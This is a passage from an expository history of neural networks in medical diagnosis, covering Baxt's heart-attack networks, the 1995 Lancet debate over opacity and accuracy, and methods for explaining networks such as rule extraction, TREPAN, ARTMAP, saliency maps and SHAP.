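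Hart and Wyatt had trouble telling which, and here the network's opacity did matter. MYCIN's developers could trace a wrong answer to the rule responsible, but Hart and Wyatt had no equivalent way to trace their network's errors. They therefore called for more informative diagnostics and for better statistics for exploring the data and monitoring training. These tools would help the people who build a network, but a doctor at the bedside would need different ones.

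They also worried about the "undisciplined use" of networks and the difficulty of validating them. Disciplined use of any decision aid requires enough cases, fresh test data and an honest count of the errors. The 1982 protocol had matched physicians when tested on 468 patients, but its developers still said it was not ready for routine use. By 1988 a newer version showed promise of making admission decisions as effectively as unaided physicians, at lower cost, but *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients* (1988) left open whether physicians would do better with the protocol than without it.

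Most of the evidence in the critique concerned poor performance and small samples, both of which a larger study could fix. The argument about opacity is harder to answer with more data because it concerns faults that a test will miss. It would also apply to an accurate network, as Wyatt argued in a 1995 editorial, but the chest-pain experiment could not show how serious those faults would be. Hart and Wyatt still thought networks might have much to offer as components of decision aids if people better understood how to train and check them.

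## The heart-attack network and the 1995 dispute in The Lancet

Hart and Wyatt's chest-pain network was too inaccurate to use, so no hospital had to decide whether its opacity mattered. William Baxt, an emergency physician at the University of California, San Diego, built far more accurate networks for the same problem. He reported that in testing, his first network, from 1990, correctly identified 92% of the patients who had had heart attacks and 96% of those who had not.

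A network could score well on such patients by relying on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, because many heart attacks show up clearly on it. Baxt therefore removed every patient whose ECG showed evidence of a heart attack. The network still identified 80% of the remaining heart attacks.

But about a third of his 356 patients had had a heart attack, far more than an emergency department usually finds among people with chest pain. A fairer test would enroll patients as they arrived.

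### The network against the physicians

Baxt published such a test in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 1991. He trained the network on 351 patients admitted because a heart attack seemed likely. Its 20 inputs came from the patient's history, the physical examination and the ECG. He then tested it on 331 consecutive adults who came to the emergency department with pain in the front of the chest. The network had a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 96.2%, against 77.7% and 84.7% for the physicians who saw the same patients. An accompanying editorial by Guerriere and Detsky was titled "Neural networks: what are they?", which suggests that the method was unfamiliar to the journal's readers.

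The 1991 test included only a few dozen heart attacks. Baxt and Skora (1996), in *Prospective validation of artificial neural network trained to identify acute myocardial infarction*, made the same comparison on 1,070 adults at a Californian teaching hospital. The physicians recorded whether they thought each patient had had a heart attack, and the network made a diagnosis from the data the physicians had collected. Only 7% of the patients had had one. The counts in the last two rows of the table are approximations calculated from the percentages.

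| | Network | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 96.0% (91.2–100%) | 73.3% (63.3–83.3%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 96.0% (94.8–97.2%) | 81.1% (78.7–83.5%) |
| Heart attacks missed, out of 75 | 3 | 20 |
| False alarms among the other 995 patients | 40 | 188 |

About 64% of the patients the network flagged had actually had a heart attack, compared with 23% of those the physicians flagged. A different threshold cannot explain the gap, because the network did better on both measures.

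The physicians missed a much larger share of heart attacks than the roughly 2% later estimated for American emergency departments, but the two figures measure different things. Baxt and Skora's physicians gave an opinion on whether a heart attack had happened. A doctor who thinks one probably has not can still admit the patient for observation, and the low admission threshold worked out earlier suggests that many would. The 20 "missed" patients were therefore not necessarily sent home, so the study is better evidence about diagnosis than about safety.

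The network also depended on the physicians for its data. A doctor who already suspects a heart attack may ask more carefully about sweating, or read a doubtful ECG as abnormal, and the network's inputs would then reflect some of that suspicion. The first Epic Sepsis Model had a similar problem because it used antibiotic orders as an input. The physicians' suspicions cannot fully explain the heart-attack network's accuracy, since the physicians themselves did worse, but the network might be less accurate if someone less skilled collected the data.

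Baxt and Skora compared the network's diagnoses with the physicians'. They did not test what physicians would do after seeing its output, so their results give no evidence that it changed anyone's care. A doctor whose diagnosis differed from the network's would have had to decide which was wrong, and the network's weights would not have helped with that decision.

### What drove the diagnoses

Some of Baxt's improvements made the system harder to follow. *Improving the Accuracy of an Artificial Neural Network* (Baxt, 1992) combined two differently trained networks, so anyone tracing a diagnosis had two sets of weights to read. If the output of one network passed a threshold, the other, trained on high-risk patients, gave the diagnosis. The pair found 39 of 40 heart attacks, as did a single network with the same training information, but reduced false alarms from 19 to 5 among 306 patients.

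But Baxt also wanted to know what his networks had learned, and in 1992 he published an analysis of the clinical variables that influenced their decisions. The usual method for this is sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to the sensitivity of a diagnostic test. In *Artificial neural networks for diagnosis and survival prediction in colon cancer*, Ahmed (2005) explains that the analyst changes one input, records how much the output changes, and averages the result over all patients. The inputs can then be ranked by their effect.

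An average can hide large individual effects. In the invented two-finding network described earlier, the effect of x₁ reverses when x₂ is present. If half the patients have x₂, the average effect of x₁ is zero, even though x₁ has a large effect for every patient. A chart of the individual effects would show two peaks, at about +98 and −98 percentage points.

Baxt saw something like this in the heart-attack network, where the effects of some clinical findings clustered around two values. In *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction*, Baxt (1994) concluded that there were two clusters because the same finding had a different effect depending on which other findings came with it. So the hidden units were picking up interactions that nobody had specified, as advocates of neural networks claimed they could.

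Surprisingly, some of the network's decisions rested on associations that differed from what medical schools taught. There are at least three possible explanations. The network may have found a real pattern that doctors had overlooked, it may have fitted a coincidence in a few hundred records, or the pattern may have been real among the patients in Baxt's training data but not among patients in general.

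The last explanation is worth taking seriously because the network was trained only on patients whom doctors had admitted. Suppose doctors admit people with mild pain only when something else is worrying, such as a long history of heart disease. Mild pain will then go with a bad history among admitted patients, and a network that has too little information about the history may learn to treat mild pain as a warning sign. That association would be wrong if applied to everyone who walks into the emergency department.

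In *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects* (1995), Baxt and White, an economist at the same university, addressed the problem that an input's apparent effect might be a coincidence. The bootstrap creates a new sample by drawing patients at random from the original one, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst repeats the calculation on many such samples to see how much each input's effect varies. If the effect is positive in some samples and negative in others, it is not a sound basis for a medical theory.

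The bootstrap cannot detect a bias in how patients entered the study, since every new sample has the same bias. It also measures an average or typical effect more easily than it explains one patient's diagnosis. Baxt's analyses could give a researcher ideas to test, but a doctor who disagreed with the network about a particular patient would still have had little information for judging its diagnosis. Later researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks, partly to fill this gap.

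### Wyatt's count and StatLog's reply

In late 1995 *The Lancet* ran a series of articles on neural networks. *Introduction to neural networks* (Cross, Harrison and Kennedy, 1995) explained the method, Baxt reviewed its clinical uses, and Dybowski and Gant covered pathology and medical laboratories. Jeremy Wyatt wrote a sceptical commentary, "Nervous about artificial neural networks?".

Wyatt repeated the black-box objection and also criticized the networks' accuracy, which their advocates considered their main advantage. In a passage that Dybowski and Gant quote, he cited StatLog, a large European project that had compared five neural networks with 19 statistical and decision-tree methods on 22 datasets. A neural network was the most accurate on only one dataset, of DNA sequences. Traditional statistical methods were the most accurate on 15, including all three medical datasets.

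If this was right, doctors who used a network gave up a readable model and got nothing in return. But the StatLog researchers had drawn a different conclusion from the same results. They wrote that carefully used networks, measured by error rate, seemed to be "either the best or near best" in nearly all cases.

Both statements can be true because Wyatt counted only which method won on each dataset, not by how much. A method that came a close second on all 22 datasets would have scored zero on his count. The StatLog results for the three medical datasets show how much the margins matter. In the table, lower numbers are better, and the "default" is the best result possible from giving every patient the same answer.

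| Dataset | Measure | Best method | Best neural network | Back-propagation network | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (768 women) | Error rate | Logistic regression, 22.3% | DIPOL92, 22.4% | 24.8% | 35.0% |
| Severe head injury (900 patients) | Average cost of errors | Logistic regression, 17.96 | Cascade correlation, 19.46 | 21.53 | 44.10 |
| Heart disease (270 patients) | Average cost of errors | Naive Bayes, 0.374 | Cascade correlation, 0.467 | 0.574 | 0.560 |

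On the diabetes data, logistic regression beat the best network by 0.1 percentage points, or about one woman out of 768. Wyatt counted this as a clear win for statistics, but the standard error of each error rate is about 1.5 points, so a new sample could easily have reversed the order. Back-propagation, the method that Baxt and most other medical researchers used, was 2.5 points behind logistic regression. Each round of its training took almost two hours on a workstation of the time, while logistic regression took half a minute.

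The networks did much worse on the heart disease data, where back-propagation scored worse than calling every patient ill. But StatLog weighted the errors on this dataset, counting a missed case of heart disease five times as much as a false alarm. The formula for admitting patients with chest pain gives a best threshold of 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. Any program that picked the likelier answer was using a threshold of 50% and would have missed far too many patients. The StatLog researchers noted that methods that did worse than this default had generally ignored the weights when making decisions. Much of the network's poor score may therefore have come from its threshold, which is easy to change, rather than from what it had learned.

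The researchers limited their claim to error rates, but two of the three medical datasets were scored by cost. Their claim fits the diabetes results well. On heart disease, however, even the best network had costs 25% above those of naive Bayes.

None of the three datasets was an ideal test. About 40% of the values in the head injury data were missing, and the researchers filled each gap with the median for patients who had the same outcome. The filled-in values therefore gave every method information about the outcome, which a doctor would not have for a new patient.

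Wyatt's category of "traditional statistical methods" covered eight different techniques, and none of them won on most of the datasets, so a hospital could not have got all 15 wins by choosing one. Some of the winners were hardly easier to interpret than a network. SMART, which came first or joint first on three commercial and engineering datasets, is a form of projection pursuit regression, and Dybowski and Gant point out that one can regard a multilayer perceptron as a model of the same type. On one of those three datasets, SMART tied with DIPOL92, which the StatLog researchers discussed as a neural network.

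For medicine, however, Wyatt had the stronger argument. Logistic regression and naive Bayes performed best on the medical data. Doctors can read a logistic regression model coefficient by coefficient, and naive Bayes is the simple Bayesian method that the Leeds program used for abdominal pain. Even if the networks had tied on all three medical datasets, a doctor would have had good reason to choose the readable model.

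Goodman and Harrell later turned this into a rule, which Dybowski describes. The analyst fits both a linear model and a network, and keeps the linear one unless the difference in performance is statistically significant. They demonstrated the rule on data from coronary bypass patients. It puts the burden of proof on the network, which seems fair if opacity is a drawback. But with too few patients, the difference will not reach significance even if the network is better.

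### Why simple models did so well

Neither Wyatt's count nor StatLog's reply explains why hidden units added so little to medical predictions. The data may have contained complicated patterns that the networks failed to learn, or there may have been few such patterns to find.

In *A comparison between neural networks and other statistical techniques*, Plate, Band and colleagues used 9,562 complete records of cancer patients in British Columbia, including details of their smoking and drinking, to try to predict which of 28 sites in the body the cancer had affected. They set aside 3,195 records for testing. The best method was a committee of networks whose training penalised large weights. Measured by deviance, a standard index of fit, it improved by 8.3% on a guess based only on how common each cancer was. A simple regression that used little more than age and years of smoking improved on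 the same guess by 7.1%.

The researchers then invented six artificial cancers for the same patients, setting the risks to follow thresholds and interactions. On these, the networks predicted about as well as models given the right variables from the start, and ordinary regression did considerably worse. The networks could evidently find complicated patterns in data of this kind, but the real cancers did not seem to have many that mattered for prediction.

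This suggests that a network's opacity is most worth accepting when the inputs are signals or images, in which single measurements mean little by themselves. Dybowski gives an example from sleep research, in which a network classified brain-wave recordings as deep sleep, dreaming sleep or wakefulness. The network was wrong 10.6% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a standard method that matched each recording to its nearest neighbours. The recordings came from only nine patients.

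Baxt's heart-attack network is harder to classify. Its inputs were ordinary clinical findings, yet he found strong interactions among them. The network outperformed physicians, but that does not show whether a regression with a few well-chosen interactions would have matched it.

### Mistakes in training and testing

*The Lancet* printed letters in response to the series. Jefferson and colleagues complained that many supposedly successful networks had never been compared with standard techniques, and Plate and colleagues thought the complaint was justified. According to Dybowski and Gant, Lionel Tarassenko, who worked on the sleep network, set out three conditions for reliable performance: enough data for the network to generalise, inputs that carried useful information, and a balanced training set when one class was rare.

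The amount of training data needed depends on the size of the network. Ahmed's rule of thumb works out at three training cases per weight, so 240 patients would support at most 80 weights. When Plate and colleagues trained plain networks with two hidden units and did nothing to restrain the training, the networks predicted cancer worse than a guess that ignored every fact about the patient.

Tarassenko's third condition deals with the fact that a network can reach 93% accuracy on Baxt and Skora's patients by never diagnosing a heart attack. Training on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients prevents this, but it also makes the network overestimate the risk. The correction is to multiply the odds from the network by the real odds of disease:

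true odds = y/(1 − y) × π/(1 − π)

Here y is the output of a network trained on equal numbers of cases with and without the disease, and π is the share of real patients who have it. If π is 7%, an output of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 × 0.075, or about 0.68, which is a risk of only about 40%. For abnormalities too rare to make up half the training set, Tarassenko recommended novelty detection, in which a model learns what normal cases look like and flags anything that differs from them.

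In *Artificial neural networks in oncology*, a paper published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2000, the statisticians Schwarzer, Vach and Schumacher searched the cancer literature for the most common "misuses" of neural networks. Some researchers underestimated error rates because they tried many networks, picked the one that did best on the test cases, and reported its score on those same cases. Others compared their network with a weak statistical method, or with none.

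Another problem was that flexible networks could fit implausible functions. Because of a handful of unusual patients, a network might predict that the risk of a tumour spreading rises as the tumour grows from one to two centimetres, then falls, then rises again. With logistic regression, the risk can only rise or fall steadily unless the analyst deliberately allows a curve. Schwarzer and colleagues observed that people usually praise the flexibility of networks, but that one could equally regard it as a major concern. The opacity of networks also hides this statistical fault, since a reader would notice such a curve at once on a graph but could not see it in the weights.

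Survival data posed a different problem, because some patients leave a study before their outcome is known. Suppose researchers want to predict death within five years. Of 100 patients, 40 die, 30 survive the five years, and 30 leave the study alive after two years. Leaving out the last group gives a death rate of 40 out of 70, or 57%. Counting them as survivors gives 40%. The true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and a network trained on either version learns its error. Statisticians had long had methods that use the two years of follow-up without guessing what happened afterward, but an ordinary network could not use this partial information.

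Schwarzer and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence so far that networks represented real progress in diagnosing cancer or predicting its course. Their conclusion was about the published studies, many of which were too poor to show progress even if there had been any. Even so, *Applications of Machine Learning in Cancer Prediction and Prognosis* later found that almost 70% of the studies it surveyed still relied mainly on neural networks. The reviewers called this "a bit disappointing" because other methods gave explanations that were easier to access.

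### Four tests for a prognostic model

In December 1995, a few weeks after Wyatt's commentary in *The Lancet*, he and the statistician Douglas Altman asked why doctors ignored almost all of the hundreds of prognostic models that researchers published every year. These models combine several facts about a patient to predict an outcome. Wyatt and Altman (1995) argued in *Prognostic models* that doctors ignored them because they did not find them credible and because there was too little evidence that the models worked. They divided the evidence into accuracy, generality and effectiveness.

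Accuracy meant doing at least as well as the doctors who would use the model, with few false positives or false negatives and well-calibrated risk estimates. For each input to the model, the test set had to contain at least five to ten patients with the outcome being predicted. By that standard, a network with 20 inputs, like Baxt's in 1991, needs 100 to 200 heart attacks in its test set. The 1996 study had about 75. Its result is still impressive, but three missed heart attacks are too few for a reliable estimate of how often the network would miss one.

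For generality, the model had to work on new patients from another time and place, and every input needed a clear definition. Even "age" could mean age at the first symptoms or at diagnosis. Baxt and Skora's patients were new but all came from one hospital.

The black-box objection falls under the requirement of clinical credibility. Wyatt and Altman wanted developers to consider every relevant finding, avoid arbitrary cut-offs, and use data that doctors can collect in time. They also wanted the model's structure to be apparent and its predictions to make sense to the doctors relying on them. They said this made neural networks "less suitable for clinical applications".

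Wyatt and Altman's reason was partly legal. They wrote that if a patient sued, the law would treat doctors as "learned intermediaries" only if the doctors could understand the model. A learned intermediary is an expert who stands between a product and the patient and uses professional judgement to decide whether to follow the product's advice, which is hard to do with a black box. Wyatt and Altman were predicting how courts would rule, as hardly any had considered such a case at the time.

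The other reason was that doctors would not use a model unless they believed in it, however accurate it was. Wyatt and Altman's own example of APACHE III counts against this. They named it as one of the few models in routine use, and its owner had kept the equation secret. Intensive care doctors were evidently willing to use a score whose structure they could not see. They may have trusted it because they recognised the inputs, because it had been tested on many patients, or because their colleagues used it. Doctors could have trusted a neural network for any of the same reasons.

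Wyatt and Altman argued that even a credible and accurate model needed evidence of clinical effectiveness. They compared accuracy figures to laboratory tests of a drug, which nobody would accept as a reason to prescribe it. They wanted controlled trials that measured whether giving doctors the predictions changed what they did or how their patients fared. Very few prognostic models of any kind had undergone such a trial. At least 28 trials had tested computerised decision support more broadly, and many had found some benefit.

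Baxt kept working on the accuracy of his networks. Baxt, Shofer and colleagues (2002) showed in *A neural computational aid to the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction* that a network could stay accurate with an average of 5% of its input data missing, which made it better suited to a busy emergency department. They still described it as a "potential" aid to diagnosis, twelve years after Baxt's first network.

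## Rules extracted from trained networks, and the explanation methods that followed

Baxt's analyses showed which findings mattered across hundreds of patients, but a doctor treating one patient wanted reasons specific to that patient. From the late 1980s, some computer scientists tried to provide them by training a network as usual and then deriving if-then rules from it for doctors to read. Dybowski described this "rule extraction" as a response to clinicians who would not use a model they could not interpret, even a highly accurate one.

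Rule extraction also seemed likely to save work. The builders of an expert system had to get its rules from specialists and then debug them, which was slow and expensive. A network could instead learn from past cases, and a program could then extract rules from it.

### Gallant's connectionist expert systems

Gallant (1987) described an early attempt to draw rules from a network in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* ("connectionist" was then a common word for neural networks). His program, MACIE, asked users for missing facts and justified its conclusions with if-then rules, much as MYCIN did, "even though there are no such rules in the knowledge base". The knowledge base was a table of whole-number weights.

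A small example of Gallant's shows how a program can reason from such a table. The network uses three inputs, V1 to V3, to choose between three conclusions, G1 to G3. An input counts as +1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if it is not yet known. The network chooses the conclusion with the highest total.

| Conclusion | Constant | Weight on V1 | Weight on V2 | Weight on V3 | Total if V2 is true and the rest unknown |
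|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 is 7 points ahead of G2. The weights of these two conclusions differ by only 1 on V1 and by only 1 on V3, so the missing facts can narrow the gap by at most 2 points, and the program can already rule out G2. It then requests the value of V3, because G1 wins if V3 is true and G3 wins if it is false, whatever the value of V1.

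If V3 turns out to be false, "V2 is true and V3 is false, therefore G3" is a correct justification. This rule follows from the weights, although nobody wrote it, and it holds for any value of V1.

Gallant's main demonstration was a program for finding faults in an imaginary lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges. It chose between eight faults and normal operation, and was right on about 81% of noisy test examples, compared with 51% for always giving the most common answer. It could diagnose a problem with the hydrogen supply even when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, if the other gauges fitted the pattern. Gallant thought someone writing rules by hand would tend to look only at the hydrogen gauges.

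Neither of these networks had hidden units, so each total was a weighted sum, and it was easy to calculate how far a missing fact could change it. The medical networks that critics complained about were harder to analyze because their hidden units fed into one another.

### Writing rules for one unit at a time

One way to extract rules from a network with hidden units is to write rules for each unit and then combine them. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich reviewed methods of this kind in a chapter of Dybowski and Gant's 2001 book. One of them was Subset, which Towell and Shavlik described in 1993. It treats every unit as either on or off.

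Take an invented unit with four yes/no inputs that switches on when:

4a + 3b + 2c − 2d > 5

Subset first looks for groups of positively weighted inputs that add up to more than 5. No input is enough by itself. Together a and b make 7, a and c make 6, and all three make 9, but b and c make exactly 5 and fall short. The method then checks whether d could spoil any of the successful groups. If d is present, it takes away 2, which brings a and b down to 5 and a and c down to 4. All three together still make 7. That gives three rules for when the unit is on:

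- a, b and c are present
- a and b are present and d is absent
- a and c are present and d is absent

These rules agree with the unit on all 16 possible combinations of inputs, and a doctor could read them in a few seconds.

Each hidden unit requires a separate search. Each extra input doubles the number of groups to search, because every existing group can occur with or without it. Four inputs make 16 groups, 20 inputs (as in Baxt's 1991 network) make about a million, and 37 inputs make 137 billion.

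Fu, who had published a similar method in 1991, limited the number of conditions in a rule, at the risk of missing important ones. Later methods sorted the inputs by weight. If one pair of inputs is too weak to switch the unit on, any pair with smaller weights is too, so the program can skip it. This saved a lot of time, but the running time still grew exponentially in the worst cases.

Towell and Shavlik had another method, called M-of-N, which puts inputs with similar weights into groups and looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". To apply the idea to our unit, we can count the absence of d as worth 2 points instead of counting its presence as −2. The four conditions are then worth 4, 3, 2 and 2, and the unit needs more than 7. If we treat them as equal, each is worth 2.75 on average, so any three are enough and any two are not. The three rules shrink to one:

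- at least three of these four conditions hold: a is present, b is present, c is present, d is absent

This is easier to remember, but it is wrong. A patient with b and c but neither a nor d satisfies the rule, yet the unit's sum is only 5 and it stays off. (The real method would probably not put weights of 4 and 2 in the same group, and it readjusts the thresholds afterwards, but any averaging of unequal weights carries this risk.)

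### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is the match between an explanation and what the model computes. Researchers usually measure it as the share of test cases in which the extracted rules and the network produce the same output. The three-of-four rule matches the unit on 15 of the 16 combinations, so its fidelity is about 94% if all combinations are equally common, but it would be 80% in a clinic where a fifth of the patients have b and c without a or d.

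A rule can be unfaithful to the unit it describes and still diagnose patients correctly. If most people with b and c but neither a nor d have the disease, the three-of-four rule will diagnose them better than the unit does. But a doctor who relied on the rule to understand the unit would not learn that the unit misses these patients.

An extracted rule that agrees with the network on every test case may still not describe what the network uses. Suppose that the test patients who were sweating were exactly the ones who had nausea. A rule that mentioned only nausea would then always agree with a network that used only sweating. The rule would wrongly predict the network's output for a patient who had nausea without sweating, and a doctor who had read the rule would not see why.

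Treating units as switches can also cause errors. For example, an output unit might add the values of two hidden units and turn on only if the total is above 1.5. If each hidden unit has a value of 0.6, the total is 1.2 and the output stays off. A method that rounds both values up to 1 gets a total of 2 and wrongly treats the output as on.

### Querying the network instead

Some methods extract rules by observing how the network responds to different inputs, without examining its weights. Saito and Nakano tried this on a medical diagnosis network in 1988. They skipped meaningless combinations of symptoms and limited how many symptoms could occur together, but according to Andrews and his co-authors, the method still produced an exceedingly large number of rules for a fairly simple problem.

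In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik produced a much shorter description of a network with TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate it. TREPAN first replaces the real diagnoses in the training data with the network's answers, since the aim is to describe the network rather than the disease. It then looks for the question that best separates the patients the network classifies as ill from those it classifies as healthy. The question may be about one finding, or about whether at least M of N findings are present. Each answer leads to a new branch, where TREPAN looks for another question.

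Programs that build decision trees directly from patient records tend to have too little data to choose later questions well, because only a few records may fit a branch after four or five questions. TREPAN can generate as many extra patient records as it needs and use the network to label them. Craven and Shavlik set it to use at least 1,000 cases, real or generated, to choose each question.

To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN calculates:

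(share of cases that reach the branch) × (share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree)

The method extends the branch with the highest score, where a new question could most improve the tree's fidelity to the network. It closes a branch once the network gives nearly all the cases there the same answer. In these experiments it also stopped at 15 questions to keep the tree readable.

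One of the tests used records of 303 heart disease patients, with 13 facts about each. The networks were right about 84.5% of the patients they had not trained on, and TREPAN's trees were right about 81.8%. C4.5, a standard program that learned its trees directly from the patients' records, was right about 71.0%. TREPAN had an advantage over C4.5 because it built its trees to copy the networks, and so could also learn from extra cases that the networks had labelled. Its trees were also smaller, averaging about 12 questions to C4.5's 17.5, although some of the questions were more complicated.

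The heart disease trees had a fidelity of 94.1%, so the tree and the network disagreed on about 18 of the 303 patients. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, either the tree or the network was right each time. The accuracy figures imply that the network was right in about 13 of these cases and the tree in about five. A program could warn the doctor about these patients by comparing the two answers, but it would miss patients for whom the tree and the network agreed for different reasons.

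TREPAN's invented patients may be a weakness because it draws each of their values separately, except those already fixed by earlier questions in the tree. It can therefore combine values that hardly ever occur in the same person, and some of the tree's questions may describe how the network classifies unrealistic patients.

It is also unclear how much the heart disease networks needed explaining. Craven and Shavlik used the data to choose the number of hidden units in each network, and zero was one of the options. They did not report results for a plain logistic regression. Regressions did well on other medical data, so a hospital would want to see that comparison before training a network and then a tree to explain it.

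A hospital could also discard the network and use the tree. Rudin later argued that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. TREPAN's tree was not completely faithful, but using it alone would have lowered accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points and would have shown the actual reasons for every diagnosis. Other researchers went further and built models that were readable from the start, including for pneumonia.

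### ARTMAP and the heart-attack rules

Harrison, Cross and colleagues instead used ARTMAP in their chapter of Dybowski and Gant's book. This type of network stores patterns of typical cases and has no hidden units to interpret. During training, ARTMAP compares each patient with its stored patterns. If it finds one that is similar enough and predicts the right diagnosis, it adjusts that pattern to take account of the new patient. If not, it starts a new pattern. Each pattern can be printed with its diagnosis as a rule.

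They tried this on 970 consecutive patients who came to the Royal Infirmary in Edinburgh with chest pain in late 1993, 191 of whom had had a heart attack. The study included patients the doctors had sent home, whom the researchers contacted later to check the diagnosis. Baxt's 1991 network had trained only on admitted patients, so this sample better represented the people a decision aid would see.

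The researchers trained ten networks on the same 670 patients in ten different orders, because the order affects which patterns ARTMAP forms. They used another 150 patients to decide which patterns to prune, and deleted those that covered few patients or often gave the wrong diagnosis. The last 150 patients, 30 of them with heart attacks, were the test set.

The best patterns for heart attacks produced 18 rules, including these:

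- if the patient smokes and has central chest pain and ECG changes that suggest ischaemia, then heart attack
- if the patient is over 65 and has central chest pain and sweating, then heart attack
- if the patient has central chest pain, then heart attack

Harrison and his co-authors pointed out that the rules together resembled a textbook description of a heart attack, although nobody had given the networks any medical knowledge. But a doctor who followed the last rule literally would diagnose a heart attack in everyone with central chest pain, including people with angina.

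The network did not apply the printed rule literally, because ARTMAP's patterns compete and the closest match determines the diagnosis. The central-pain pattern is chosen only if no other pattern fits the patient better, a condition the printed rule leaves out. To know when the rule applies, a doctor would have to compare it with the network's other patterns, and each network still had about 49 patterns after pruning. Wyatt made much the same complaint about large expert systems, in which the role of a rule depends on all the others.

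The most accurate version was also harder to read than a single network.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert diagnoses, all 970 patients | 83.0% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| One unpruned network (average of ten) | 80.9% | 59.0% | 86.3% |
| One pruned network (average of ten) | 83.6% | 52.0% | 91.5% |
| Series of voting networks | 82.7% | 86.7% | 81.7% |

The pruned networks had the highest accuracy in the table, yet they missed almost half of the heart attacks.

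The voting system first used three networks that the researchers had pruned to miss as few heart attacks as possible. If all three ruled out a heart attack, the system did too. Otherwise it used two networks pruned to avoid false alarms, and if both found a heart attack, the system diagnosed one. Any remaining patients got the majority verdict of five other, more balanced networks. The system did about as well as the experts, but the test set had 30 heart attacks, so each one missed or caught changed the sensitivity by more than three percentage points. A doctor who wanted the reasons for a majority verdict would have had to read a rule from each of the five networks, and some of those rules might have supported the opposite diagnosis.

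The votes may have been more helpful than the rules. The first two stages diagnosed 54 of the test patients and were wrong about only two. The last stage was wrong about more than a quarter of the rest. A doctor who knew which stage had produced a diagnosis would have had a much better idea of how far to trust it.

### The breast cytology rules

The same team trained ARTMAP networks on 313 samples of breast cells and tested them on another 100. The inputs were ten yes/no features that a person recorded while looking at the cells. A consultant pathologist with ten years' experience correctly diagnosed 91% of the samples in the full set, and a junior doctor 71%.

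To get a short list of rules, the researchers pruned each network from about 60 patterns to between three and nine. This left 14 different rules. Under these rules, a sample with none of the ten features was benign. A sample was malignant if some of its cell clusters were more than two nuclei thick, some cells had several easily visible nucleoli (small bodies inside the nucleus), and some nuclei were both large and at least twice the width of others.

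The presence of "foamy" macrophages (a type of immune cell) indicated a benign sample on its own, but it also appeared in rules for cancer alongside more worrying features. The expert pathologist who checked the rules agreed with most of them but attached no importance to foamy macrophages. Another pathologist thought foamy macrophages suggested a benign sample unless the cells also had obvious signs of malignancy, as the rules implied. The rules gave the two pathologists a specific point to disagree about, which a table of weights would not have done.

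But the rules came from the pruned networks, and pruning had changed the diagnoses. Average accuracy stayed at 94%, but sensitivity fell from 96% to 90% and specificity rose from 92% to 99%. Of the 52 cancers in the test set, the original networks missed about two on average and the pruned ones about five, though the pruned networks raised fewer false alarms. If a laboratory had used an original network for its diagnoses and shown doctors the short list of rules, the doctors would have been reading an explanation of a different network.

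The rules also started from features that a person had already recognised. They could explain why large nuclei counted towards a diagnosis of cancer, but not why a particular nucleus was considered large. Later networks worked directly from the pixels of an image, so a rule would have to describe the brightness of thousands of pixels.

### Saliency maps and SHAP values

Researchers developed saliency maps for images. A typical method calculates how much the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. On a chest X-ray, the result might be a bright patch over part of one lung.

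SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, also works on tables of findings. It divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction among the patient's findings. To divide it fairly, SHAP adds the findings one at a time, calculates how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages each finding's changes over every possible order.

We can calculate SHAP values for the invented two-finding network from the start of the report, which gives a risk of about 99% if exactly one finding is present and about 1% otherwise. If each finding occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other, the average prediction is 50%. For a patient who has x₁ but not x₂, learning either fact first leaves the expected risk at 50%, because the other finding is still equally likely to be present or absent. Learning the second fact raises it to about 99%. Averaged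 over both orders, the presence of x₁ and the absence of x₂ each get a SHAP value of about +25 percentage points.

For a patient who has both findings, the presence of x₁ gets −25 points instead. Each set of values adds up correctly, and together the two patients show that the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. But a doctor who saw only the first patient's values would learn that x₁ raised the risk by 25 points and could easily conclude that it always does. The rule "one finding but not both" explains this network better, but it does not appear in the SHAP values.

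A saliency map that outlines the lungs on a chest X-ray can also mislead, because it may look convincing simply by marking where a doctor would look. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues published what they called sanity checks for these maps, which included explaining networks that had not been trained. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* recounts that explanations of untrained networks could still look reassuring. If a method draws much the same map before and after training, the map cannot show what the network learned.

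Some saliency methods failed these checks. That does not justify rejecting every method, but passing the checks is only a minimum requirement. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations may not reveal when a network relies on a spurious correlation. For example, a network might recognise which hospital took an X-ray and use that to predict the diagnosis. Finding such errors before they harm patients is one of the main reasons for wanting explanations, so the 2022 result is probably more worrying for medicine than the failed checks.

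### Whether an explanation justifies a decision

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current approaches to explaining medical AI a "false hope" and argued that they cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. For example, if a network diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a map highlights a shadow in the right lung, the doctor knows where the important pixels are, but not whether the network responded to the shadow, the edge of a rib or something else in the same area. Even if it responded to the shadow, the patient might have a tumour rather than pneumonia.

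Part of this argument applies to any explanation, however faithful. MYCIN's commands showed exactly which rules it had used, but a doctor still had to judge whether the rules were right. A faithful explanation gives the doctor a chance to find the network's mistakes. An unfaithful one may lead the doctor to find a mistake the network did not make or overlook one it did.

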